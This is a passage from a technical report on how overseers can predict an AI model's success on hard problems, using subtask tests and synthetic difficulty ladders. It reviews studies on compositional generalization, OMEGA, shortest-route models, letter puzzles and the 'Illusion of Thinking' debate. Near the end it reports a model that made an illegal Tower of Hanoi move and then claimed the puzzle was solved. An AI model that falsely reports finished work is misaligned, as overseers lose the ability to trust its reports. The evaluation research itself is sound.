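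A gap between accuracy on cells and accuracy on whole grids doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks an ability. If errors are independent, 98% accuracy per cell gives about 13% of 100-cell grids entirely right, and any accuracy between 80% and 97.7% puts the model in the "gap" category. On a 3 × 3 grid, 80% accuracy per cell already gives 13% of grids entirely right, so the same model would fall outside the category. The criterion therefore depends partly on grid size. Ingram and Merritt show that 56.3% of puzzles still qualify under stricter limits (over 85% of cells, under 5% of grids), but this doesn't answer the objection, because a model with independent errors and 85% to 97% accuracy per cell would also meet those limits on a 100-cell grid.

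Copying can also inflate cell accuracy. If a puzzle changes only 5 of 100 cells, a model that returns the input unchanged gets 95% of cells right but never the whole grid. The model does lack an ability, but it has not solved any subtasks that it could combine.

A few results suggest something other than an accumulation of independent errors. On one puzzle, the model got 99.33% of cells right but no complete grids. If errors at that rate were independent, about half of 100-cell grids would be perfect, as would about 0.2% of the largest ARC grids, which have 900 cells. A model that got exactly one cell wrong in every 150-cell grid would have the observed scores. Errors that regular would suggest that the model had missed a specific rule, such as where a line should stop.

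Errors can also cluster in the opposite way, with most of them falling in some of the grids. Ingram and Merritt cite an earlier model, Mini-ARC, that got 95.3% of cells and 41.2% of grids right. If errors were independent, it would get less than 1% of 100-cell grids right, so unless the grids were tiny, its errors must have clustered this way. To separate these cases, one would compare each puzzle's grid accuracy with the value the product rule gives for its grid size, and check whether the errors keep falling on the same kind of cell.

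### Contexts that subtask training never covered

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on single steps prepares a model for chains of them. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained one copy of the model on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 in a list, and another on chains, such as inserting a number, deleting one and inserting another. The second copy had to report only the final list.

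The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters. Both copies trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step and five attempts per problem. The training problems covered five ways of storing data, including lists and search trees, and had lengths from 5 to 10, while the tests went up to length 30. For chains, the length is both the initial size of the data and the number of operations. A harder test used segment trees, which a model builds by repeatedly splitting a list in half, summarising the pieces and merging the summaries.

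| Test | After training on single operations | After training on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Often improved | About as good |
| Chains of insertions | Slight gain | Clear gain |
| Chains of insertions and deletions | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Segment trees | Near zero as length grows | Much better, but falls sharply with length |

The result for mixed chains also held for an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. On segment trees, every version of Qwen was nearly perfect at the single operations, so a model that nearly always failed the longer tasks would still have passed a test of those operations.

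To explain this, He and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of failing the whole task. A context here is the set of operations that are ready to carry out at some point in a solution, together with their inputs. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-step training problems, q(c) the share of those problems with context c, and v(c) the average number of times that context comes up in a chain, as long as the model has made no mistake. Then

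$$P(\text{whole wrong}) \le C\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{v(c)}{q(c)}$$

The bound holds even if errors at different steps are correlated. C is at least the number of steps, provided the model has some chance of reaching each step without a mistake, and equals it only if single-step training has the same mix of contexts as the chains. If the mixes match exactly, a ten-step chain with a 1% single-step error rate has at most a 10% chance of failure.

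A poor match makes C much larger. Suppose there are only two contexts, an ordinary one that makes up 99% of single-step training and a rare one that makes up 1%. A ten-step chain contains the ordinary one eight times and the rare one twice, so C is 2/0.01 = 200. A model that always handles the ordinary context but gets the rare one wrong half the time has a single-step error rate of only 0.5%. Yet it fails 75% of the chains if errors on the two rare steps are independent. The bound on the failure rate is 200 × 0.5% = 100%, which rules nothing out.

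He and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved in general. For example, a model that inserts the numbers 1 to 50 into an empty list might go wrong only on the last insertion. Its error rate is 2% when the 50 insertions are tested separately, so by the product rule it should complete 36% of chains, but it completes none.

For a context that never occurs in single-step training, q(c) is zero and the bound doesn't apply. Segment trees contain many such contexts. After the first split, the model has to choose which of the two halves to work on, a choice that never arises in a single-step problem. Even perfect accuracy on single steps doesn't limit errors in those choices. The support problem therefore also applies to the intermediate states of a solution, which the overseer can't see by inspecting the question.

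The proof assumes that a step is no harder inside a long prompt than on its own, so it doesn't account for the model losing track of the plan. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee optimistic.

Their experiment doesn't establish how much of the failure came from contexts that training didn't cover and how much from accumulated errors. A segment tree for 30 numbers takes 147 operations. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per operation would build the whole tree correctly 1% of the time, and one with 99.5% accuracy would do so 48% of the time, although both would look nearly perfect in a test of single operations. The copy trained on chains also practised 5 to 10 operations per problem, while the other practised one, so some of its advantage may come from extra practice.

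Transfer worked much better in the reverse direction. Training on chains improved single operations about as much as training on those operations directly. Theory partly explains this: if a wrong first step always ruins the answer, a model that fails 20% of chains can get the first step wrong at most 20% of the time. This limit is loose and covers only contexts that can occur at the start of a chain. Training on chains also did not teach new skills. A model trained on ordinary search trees improved only modestly on a two-dimensional version that requires an extra operation, and training on that version directly helped far more.

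A pilot study with software tools found the same asymmetry. One model was trained on 300 requests that need a single function call and another on 300 that need several. The pilot is weaker evidence about chains than the main experiment, because some of the multi-call requests ask for separate things, such as the weather in several cities, so no call depends on the result of another. The model trained on single calls may also have just learned to stop after one.

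### Labels built from subproblems

If a model is better at solving the parts of a problem than the whole, its answers to the parts might help it learn to solve the whole. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this. A model solves the subproblems, a rule combines its answers into a label for the larger problem, and the model trains on those labels. The process then repeats on still larger problems. The experimenters specified how to split each problem.

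With small transformers of 14.2 million parameters, this method extended addition from 3–7 digits to 23, route-finding from one room to 13, and a task about repeated symbols from strings of at most 10 symbols to strings of 83. Models that instead trained on their own direct answers to the larger problems made little or no progress on addition and route-finding.

The method was sensitive to errors on the subtasks. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

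Correct answers to the subtasks could also combine into a wrong label. In the addition task, the rule splits long numbers into blocks, adds the blocks and writes the sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, so the label is 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the next block. Training on these wrong labels eventually made the model worse. Removing every example with a carry between blocks let it improve again, and it still learned to solve sums with such carries, perhaps because it had practised carrying within blocks.

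Filtering didn't help in the task of finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The parts 01111 and 11200 have longest runs of four and two, so the rule gives four, but the joined string contains a run of six 1s. If a filter removes these cases, no training label exceeds the longest run in either part. With or without the filter, the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the parts. Overall accuracy was still high because such runs are rare.

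Shin and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels is at most the chance that at least one part is wrong plus the chance that the rule gives a wrong answer from correct parts. This holds even if the errors are not independent. With three parts that are each wrong 4% of the time and a rule that fails on correct parts 5% of the time, at most 17% of labels are wrong. If the model gets 40% of whole problems wrong when it answers directly, the combined labels are more accurate than its direct answers.

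The method also worked on more realistic tasks, with the same weaknesses. In one, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote chains of text-processing commands. It had trained on all 119 commands individually and kept practicing them, but 30 never appeared in its training chains. On test chains of two to six commands, it scored 88% when all commands had appeared in training chains, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. Some of the drop could be due to which commands the experimenters left out, but the drop fits the finding that practicing a step alone may not prepare a model to combine it with others.

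In the other task, the models answered questions that require two to four facts in succession, and the labels were built using annotated subquestions. In the first round, 45% of the labels were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest, which has 9 billion parameters. All the models improved, but the smallest improved the least.

Imperfect labels can still be useful for training. On chains of five string operations, reinforcement learning alone never found a correct answer to reward. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily. But an overseer who used those labels as answers would be wrong almost one time in four.

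### Failing to find or hold the plan

The clearest evidence of a failure to combine steps comes from *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. The researchers tested each model in three ways on the same question, such as finding the sum of two values in a chart. The model had to read the two values from the image, calculate the answer from the correct values without the image, and answer the original question directly. The researchers also tried a two-call method, in which the model reads the values in one call and calculates from its own readings in the next. The table gives accuracy on charts.

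| Model | Reads the values | Calculates from correct values | Answers directly | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 79.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 82.1% |

On chart questions where a model passed both separate tests, it still failed the direct question 20.5% to 38.2% of the time. With three values to combine instead of two, Qwen passed both tests on 26 questions but answered 25 of them wrong when asked directly. Across charts and a second set of computer-generated scenes, 17.7% to 75.6% of all direct errors were on questions where the model had passed both tests.

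Accumulation is an unlikely explanation when there are only two steps. The two-call results suggest that the models could do both steps but failed to hold or use the values when they had to answer at once, so a natural remedy is to have them write the values out. Wang and colleagues trained models to write the values before the answer, which raised accuracy on charts to between 86.0% and 94.0%. Models trained on answers alone reached 72.8% to 87.7%, and those trained to write the same values after the answer scored about the same, so the order mattered.

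Enough training on the whole task can also repair these failures. On the generated scenes, ordinary training on answers, with 158,226 training questions, fixed about 94% to 95% of the failures. In preliminary tests, however, He and colleagues found that requiring their models to report every intermediate state lowered final accuracy, possibly because the format disrupted the models' reasoning.

According to Wang and colleagues, Press and colleagues reported composition gaps in text-only models in the 2023 paper *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The term "composition gap" describes a pattern of results and doesn't identify its cause.

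None of these experiments tests whether a model can find a plan by itself. The chart questions specify which values to use, and Shin and colleagues supply the subproblems. OracleLadder comes closer, since some models that failed problems on their own solved them when given a correct roadmap. For an unsolved problem, finding the plan may be the hardest part, and milestones written by someone else cannot test it.

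### What the overseer can conclude

Passing every subtask shows that the model can do each step, in the form tested, at about the measured rate. If a problem has ten steps and the model fails each at most 1% of the time, it gets all ten right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the errors are independent. This supports a claim about the whole problem only if the ten steps cover everything the problem requires, including choosing what to do next and combining the results, and the error rates stay as low in the full solution.

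The overseer can check part of the second condition by starting the model from a correct intermediate state and asking it to continue for several steps whose results are known. If the model does worse than the product rule predicts from its success rates on single steps, the subtask test has missed something. A pass is weaker evidence if the model practised only isolated steps in training than if it practised whole tasks of the same kind.

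Failing a subtask shows that the model can't reliably do that subtask as posed. It predicts failure on the whole problem only if every way of reaching the answer requires that subtask's exact result. On the generated scenes, Molmo read both counts correctly for 20.9% of questions but answered 32.4% correctly, so on at least 11.5% of all questions it answered correctly without reading both counts correctly. Some of these questions ask only which of two counts is larger, and a model can get that right with both counts slightly wrong.

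If the step is unavoidable, the overseer may be able to get its result from another source, such as a calculator or an expert. The overseer then has to test the model again with the correct result in its prompt, because success on the other subtasks doesn't show that the model can use a result it did not produce.

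## Building a synthetic difficulty ladder

Solved problems as hard as the target are scarce, but a program can generate any number of artificial problems and work out their answers. It can also set their difficulty directly, while people have to estimate the difficulty of natural problems. A difficulty ladder arranges the generated problems into sets, called rungs, that get harder along one measurable property (the difficulty axis) while other properties stay fixed. The overseer trains the model on the lower rungs and measures its accuracy on the higher ones.

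### The procedure

In the savings example, the target needs about nine steps, while the training problems need two or three. A ladder for this change could use the same account, with deposits of $50 a month, 10% yearly interest and a $5 yearly fee. One problem could be to find the balance after four years if the bank also rounds to the nearest cent each year.

1. Choose one axis that matches the way the target is harder. Here it is the number of years, because each extra year adds one update of the balance.
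2. Write a generator and an exact checker. The generator varies the deposit, the rate and the fee. The checker updates the balance year by year in whole cents, and a second method should confirm its answers on small problems.
3. Set a cutoff, for example three years, and train the model only on problems at or below it. An overseer who can't train the model can still use these rungs to choose a prompt or a probe's threshold.
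4. Test several rungs above the cutoff, such as 5, 7, 9 and 10 years. Include one near the target's estimated position and one beyond it.
5. Keep length, wording and vocabulary the same on every rung. In this question only the number of years changes. With the amounts above, the balance also has four digits before the decimal point from the second year to the tenth, so the numbers don't get longer.

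A shortcut can make higher rungs about as easy as lower ones. A model that uses the formula for the balance, 5,950(1.1ⁿ − 1) before rounding, does about as much work for nine years as for three. A tiered rate, such as 10% when the balance is below $3,000 and 8% when it is above, removes the shortcut without making the question longer on higher rungs.

Some kinds of difficulty can't increase without making the text longer. For example, a 3×3 matrix has 9 entries, and a 9×9 matrix has 81. The overseer could test the effect of length with a control ladder, such as matrices of the same sizes with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The rank of such a matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is the number of non-zero entries, so the text grows but the reasoning hardly does. If accuracy falls on this ladder too, length is at least part of the cause.

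Other changes, such as introducing powers, can't be made in small steps, so the overseer has to test the savings target's use of powers with a separate group of problems.

### How many problems each rung needs

If a model's true accuracy on a rung is p and the rung has n problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 problems and 50% accuracy, this is 3.5 percentage points, for a 95% margin of about 7 points either way.

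| Problems per rung | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points |

The difference in accuracy between two rungs is less certain than the accuracy on either one. With 200 problems on each rung, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a drop of less than 10 points between neighbouring rungs could be chance. Repeated attempts at one problem don't count as extra problems, because they share whatever makes that problem easy or hard.

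An overseer who needs a failure rate below 5% can conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true rate on a rung is below that limit only if the model fails at most four of the rung's 200 problems.

### OMEGA

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds ladders for about 40 families of mathematics problems, including algebra, geometry, counting and logic puzzles. Each family has a template with parameters, and a complexity measure turns those parameters into a level. These are the levels for five of the families.

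| Family | What rises | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of a matrix | Rows | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roots of a polynomial | Highest power | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Zebra puzzles (clues about who lives in which house) | People or attributes, whichever is more | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Dividing letters among boxes | Letters | 4–6 | 6–8 | 9–10 | 11 | 12 |
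| Circle constructions | Statements | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

A level means something different in each family. The standard method for finding a rank takes work roughly proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so level 5 takes about 27 times as much work as level 1. A problem with six letters can belong to either of the first two levels. The circle problems also get about three times as long between levels 1 and 5, so a fall in accuracy there could come from the longer text.

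Some checkers also aren't guaranteed to be exact. For one family of geometry problems, the program uses image-recognition software to count the polygons in a drawing, and the software could miscount more often as the polygons get smaller.

Sun and colleagues set the training cutoff at level 2. They chose cutoffs at which the untrained model solved fewer than half of the training problems, so it had room to improve.

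#### Three kinds of generalization

The benchmark separates three kinds of generalization, adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *Exploratory* generalization extends a known method to a larger case. *Compositional* generalization combines two methods that the model learned separately. *Transformative* generalization requires a new method because the familiar one fails or becomes unwieldy.

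| Kind | Sample training problem | Sample test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative | Count the paths across a 6 × 6 grid with scattered blocked cells, moving only right or up | The same on a 10 × 10 grid, where a wall blocks the third column except for its top cell |

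The compositional problem becomes easy once the polynomials are factored into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4). The answer is x² + 1. In the transformative problem, every path must pass through the gap at the top of the wall. The only choice is the height at which the path moves from the first column to the second, which gives 10 paths.

A problem's kind depends on the training set, as does whether the problem lies outside the training structure. Counting rectangles in a 12-sided polygon is exploratory for a model trained on octagons. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the same problem is compositional because the training set covers rotated polygons and patterns in strings of letters instead.

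The transformative label also depends on which method the model uses. A model could solve the wall problem by filling in a table, without identifying the gap. The number of paths to each open cell is the sum of the numbers for the cells to its left and below it. The table needs at most 100 entries, and the method works on any such grid. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model found a new method.

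#### Results by kind

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at a time. The table shows how its accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Kind | Problems | Change on familiar problems | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Zebra puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory | Geometry | +31 | +8 |
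| Compositional | Rotated polygons with letter patterns | Nearly +70 and +16 | +15 |
| Transformative | Rank of a matrix | +56 | −30 |

Exploratory generalization was the most successful, though it varied greatly between families. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. That is four more correct answers out of 100, which could be chance. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%. The main experiment tested only level 3, one level above the training cutoff, so it can't show how quickly the benefit shrinks at higher levels.

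Compositional gains were usually small, and there was no gain on problems combining common divisors and polynomial roots. However, some of these tests don't isolate composition. In the polygon and letter-pattern setting, the model's accuracy on letter patterns alone rose from 6% to only 22%, so it could fail the combined problem just because it hadn't mastered letter patterns.

The test sets for this kind had only 20 to 50 problems. In a set of 20, the 15-point gain, from 5% to 20%, would be three more correct answers. Replacing either skill in the training set with a related one reduced the gain to between 2 and 5 points, and replacing both with unrelated skills removed it. This pattern suggests the choice of skills mattered, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

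On transformative problems, accuracy stayed at or near zero in most settings. The exception was the matrix rank problems, where accuracy started at 70% and fell to about 40% after the model was trained on the usual row-by-row method. Some of the test matrices follow a pattern that reveals the rank without that method, so the training may have taught the model to calculate where it previously looked for a pattern. In a geometry setting, accuracy rose 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the model's solutions and found that it still used the familiar method, which happened to work on the simpler test problems.

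They also tested four reasoning models from early 2025 without training them. Accuracy started high on the lowest rungs and fell towards zero on the highest. In the rank problems that DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, got wrong, calculations made up about 65% of the solution text on the lowest rung and less than 40% on the highest, while guesses about the answer became more common. The calculations were no less accurate on higher rungs, so arithmetic slips alone don't explain the fall. Those models are no longer the strongest, but the generators can add higher rungs for newer ones.

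### One model on two axes

A route across a map can be hard to find because the map is unfamiliar or because the route is long. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested these two sources of difficulty separately on the same model.

They first trained a small transformer on 10 million random walks over all the maps, including the test maps. The model learned from the walks which places were connected, but not how to find a shortest route, and it produced none at this stage. They then trained it on shortest routes of at most 20 steps on a single map of 2,000 places. For each question, the model received a start and an end and wrote a list of compass directions. The checker accepted any shortest route that used only open connections. The test maps were therefore new to the model only in that it had never seen a shortest route on them.

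On new maps, the model found over 90% of shortest routes when they were no longer than those in training. On longer routes, its accuracy fell sharply on both familiar and new maps. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves that were within the training length and tested the model on each half.

| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A half is right | 92.0% | 89.3% |
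| Both halves are right | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| The whole route is right | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| The whole route is right, given that both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The product rule explains the second row, since 0.893² is about 0.80, but not the third. When the model could solve both halves of a 31-to-40-step route, it still failed the whole route 41% of the time. Each length group had 3,000 problems, so this gap is too large to be chance. Given the midpoint, the model could solve the halves separately and join them, and would get a correct route about 80% of the time instead of 53%.

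An overseer would make opposite decisions about the same model depending on whether they looked at its results on new maps or on longer routes. If they tested it only on new maps, they would wrongly expect it to handle a 35-step route.

Tong and colleagues fitted a probe to predict how many steps remained to the destination. On a new map, the probe identified the correct one of ten distance ranges up to 86% of the time. The model may therefore transfer to new maps by tracking this distance and always moving to a connected place that is closer to the destination, a rule it can use on any map. The training routes never had more than 20 steps remaining, which could explain why the rule breaks down on longer ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

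#### Data, reinforcement learning and extra attempts

Because the researchers controlled every stage of training, they could vary one factor at a time. They measured the training data's coverage as the share of places on the training map that appeared in at least one training question. With one destination for each starting place, raising coverage from 4% to 80% increased accuracy on new maps from 8% to 78%. Adding destinations helped much less when coverage was low. With 128 destinations per starting place, accuracy reached 29% at 4% coverage and 91% at 32% coverage.

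Adding a few longer routes to the training data fixed the failure on longer routes, while better coverage of places did not. Tong and colleagues raised accuracy on 30-step routes to nearly 90% by adding routes of 32 and 34 steps, which made up about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes made the model worse. But once training includes 32-step routes, a 30-step route is inside the training range. The remedy therefore requires answers to problems slightly harder than the target. The overseer has these answers for a synthetic ladder but usually not for the actual target problem.

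Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct shortest route, never did better on either axis than the best model trained on example routes, but it was more stable. Models trained on example routes eventually got worse on longer routes after repeated passes over the same examples, while those trained with reinforcement learning stayed about level for 20 passes.

The researchers sampled ten routes for each question and kept either the most common answer or the shortest. This raised accuracy for both the model trained on examples and the one trained by reinforcement learning, but both still got worse as routes grew longer. An overseer who sees extra attempts improve accuracy on one rung therefore shouldn't assume that enough attempts would solve the next.

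These small models wrote only the route, without reasoning first. A large model that reasons in writing before it answers may not fail on longer routes as they did.

### Four grades of novelty

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). They trained the models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

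The main experiment uses two operations. *Rotate* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and *shift* moves the first letter to the end. Rotating LAMP gives YNZC, and shifting it gives AMPL. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. The table gives examples of the four grades of novelty and the share of test problems for which the model got both the steps and the answer right.

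| Grade | Training problems | Test problems | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% |
| New composition | Every pair except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 0.01% |
| Partly new operations | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% |
| Entirely new operations | Rotate, rotate | Shift, shift | 0% |

Accuracy collapsed at the first step beyond familiar problems, so exact scores hardly distinguish the other three grades. Edit distance does separate them, because it measures partial correctness by counting the changes needed to correct an output. It rose from 0.13 for new compositions to 0.17 and then 0.30 for the next two grades, where 0 is a perfect match.

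The new composition has the same layout as the table at the start of this report, which has one empty cell. Training includes *shift* as a first operation and as a second operation, but never as both in the same problem. The models always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave the wrong answer. On LAMP, for example, a model might write AMPL and then rotate it to get NZCY, as in a training problem, instead of shifting it again to get MPLA.

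Training on only three combinations does little to make a model learn what each operation means by itself, because the model can treat them as three separate tasks. Pruthi and colleagues' models, which also wrote out their intermediate results, were almost perfect on new sequences of familiar length, so a model trained from scratch can succeed on new combinations.

The operations also have properties that can distort a score. Rotating twice moves each letter 26 places and restores the original string, so a model trained only on that pair could answer by copying the input. Rotating and shifting give the same answer in either order. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on one order and tested it on the other, it got 100% of the answers right and 0% of the intermediate steps, because it kept using the order from training. Grading only the answers would count this as perfect generalization.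 Someone building a ladder should choose operations whose order matters, or check the steps too.

Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce the length they were trained on. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed on problems with a different number.

A small amount of further training data could repair a failure on unfamiliar operations. Accuracy rose quickly once the new kind of problem made up about 0.015% of that data, or 15 problems in 100,000. Failure on a rung may therefore be weak evidence about a model that has seen even a few examples of the new kind.

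Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to the difference between the training and test distributions, and support this with a theorem that bounds test error by training error plus a multiple of that difference. The theorem is too weak to explain the four grades, because its measure of difference, the total variation distance, reaches its maximum of 1 whenever training and test share no problems. The bound then exceeds the largest possible error, as it does for all three harder grades.

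#### Small models and large ones

One objection is that small models trained from scratch on a few letter puzzles may not be representative of large pretrained ones. A large model's training data contains instructions that combine thousands of operations, so training pushes it far more strongly to learn what each operation means separately.

Zhao and colleagues answer part of this objection. They found similar patterns in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also saw similar trends after fine-tuning two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kinds of puzzle. But fine-tuning on a few combinations could have taught those models to treat each combination as a separate task. A more direct test would explain both operations in the prompt and ask a large model to combine them without fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not capture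 the variety of natural language, and that failures in realistic tasks may be less obvious.

### How much of the working the training solutions include

A ladder's result can also depend on how detailed the training solutions are. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on answers alone with models trained on worked solutions of varying detail. The answer-only models were nearly perfect on familiar problems but failed badly on new combinations of subtasks, even with more than 10 million training examples. Models did better on the new combinations when the written steps were more detailed. Models trained on worked solutions also needed much less data to match the answer-only models.

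In a simple linear model analysed in the 2025 preprint *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, performance decays exponentially with the number of missing steps. As a hypothetical example, if each missing step multiplied accuracy by 0.8, leaving out three steps would reduce accuracy from 90% to about 46%.

The overseer should therefore write solutions with the same level of detail on every training rung. If the three-year savings solutions show every yearly balance but the two-year solutions give only the final one, the model has two styles to imitate, and its accuracy at nine years may depend on which one it uses. If a model trained on final answers alone fails above the cutoff, the overseer can repeat the ladder with fully written solutions before concluding that the model can't handle more years.

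Detailed steps are not enough by themselves, since the letter-puzzle models wrote out every intermediate string and still failed. The shortest-path model could be used to test whether such steps help. It wrote each move but not its position or the distance left. Adding these to the training routes would show whether it fails on longer routes because it loses track of them.

### When the training range is unknown

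Researchers who train a model from scratch know where the cutoff is. Tong and colleagues, for example, knew that their model had never seen a shortest route of more than 20 steps. With a pretrained model, the overseer usually can't tell how far up the ladder the training data went and has to guess the cutoff.

OMEGA's cutoff at level 2 limits the problems used for reinforcement learning, but the Qwen model may have read harder versions in pretraining. Zebra puzzles, for example, are popular and have many published solutions. The 53-point gain above the cutoff could mean that the model extended a method from easy puzzles to harder ones, or that training on easy puzzles drew out a method it already knew for harder ones, as Hase and colleagues suspect easy examples do. Choosing the cutoff by the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning doesn't show which happened, because a model can do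 badly on a kind of problem it has seen many times.

Because of this uncertainty, an overseer who treats three years as the cutoff may be falsely reassured when the model passes at nine years. If the model's pretraining data included many accounts running for ten years, the nine-year rung tested familiar material, and passing it gives little reason to expect success on a target beyond anything in those data.

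There are several ways to reduce the uncertainty, each with a cost:

- Use a model whose developer has published its training data, and search those data for problems on each rung. This gives a real cutoff, but the model may be weaker than the one the overseer wants to rely on.
- Invent the rules, as Zhao and colleagues did. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained models gave random answers to their puzzles, which is evidence that pretraining had not taught them the task. But a model may need its pretrained knowledge to solve the real target, so failure on invented rules can be a false alarm.
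- Test the model on every rung before and after training on the lower ones. The difference measures the effect of that training, but it doesn't reveal whether the model learned something new or started to use something it already knew.

The overseer can also use the ladder without assuming any cutoff. The generator supplies answers on every rung, so the overseer can measure the model's accuracy on the rung that matches the target's estimated number of steps. Suppose a model solves 97% of the savings problems at five years, 91% at seven, 80% at nine and 66% at ten. If the target is like the nine-year problems, the model has about a 20% chance of failing. If the estimate is one year too low, the chance is about 34%. Both are well above a 5% limit, whatever the model saw in pretraining. A high score on the same rung would be harder to rely on, because it would apply to the target only if the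 model handles the target the same way it handles the generated problems.

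## Telling a real limit from an artefact of the ladder

A sharp fall in accuracy on the upper rungs of a ladder may mean that the model lacks something those rungs require. It may also mean that the ladder is faulty, for example because some of its problems have no solution. Researchers have argued over these two readings since June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail almost completely on four kinds of puzzle once the puzzles pass a certain size.

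| Puzzle | Task | What rises | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 7 to 8 (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a row with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | Actor–agent pairs | 3 (11 crossings) |
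| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a target stack | Blocks | Varied; 30 for DeepSeek-R1 |

The moves in the table are for the shortest solutions. The Apple group tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts per rung. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed each list of moves and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

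Two further results made the collapse look like a deep limit. As the models approached the collapse, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. When the prompt included an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to follow the steps, accuracy still collapsed at about the same rung.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

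Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection is that the full list of moves for 13 disks exceeds the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, and the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the rungs above 12 disks.

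But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. When someone else re-ran the test, a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

The overseer can test this explanation by looking for the first wrong move. An answer that stops early can still contain only legal moves. On eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. After 22 correct moves, the model's next move put disk 5 on top of disk 3. Its answer continued for 40 more moves and ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

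Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so even a perfect solver would score 0% on those rungs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those rungs, but replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. This limited the length of each answer, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

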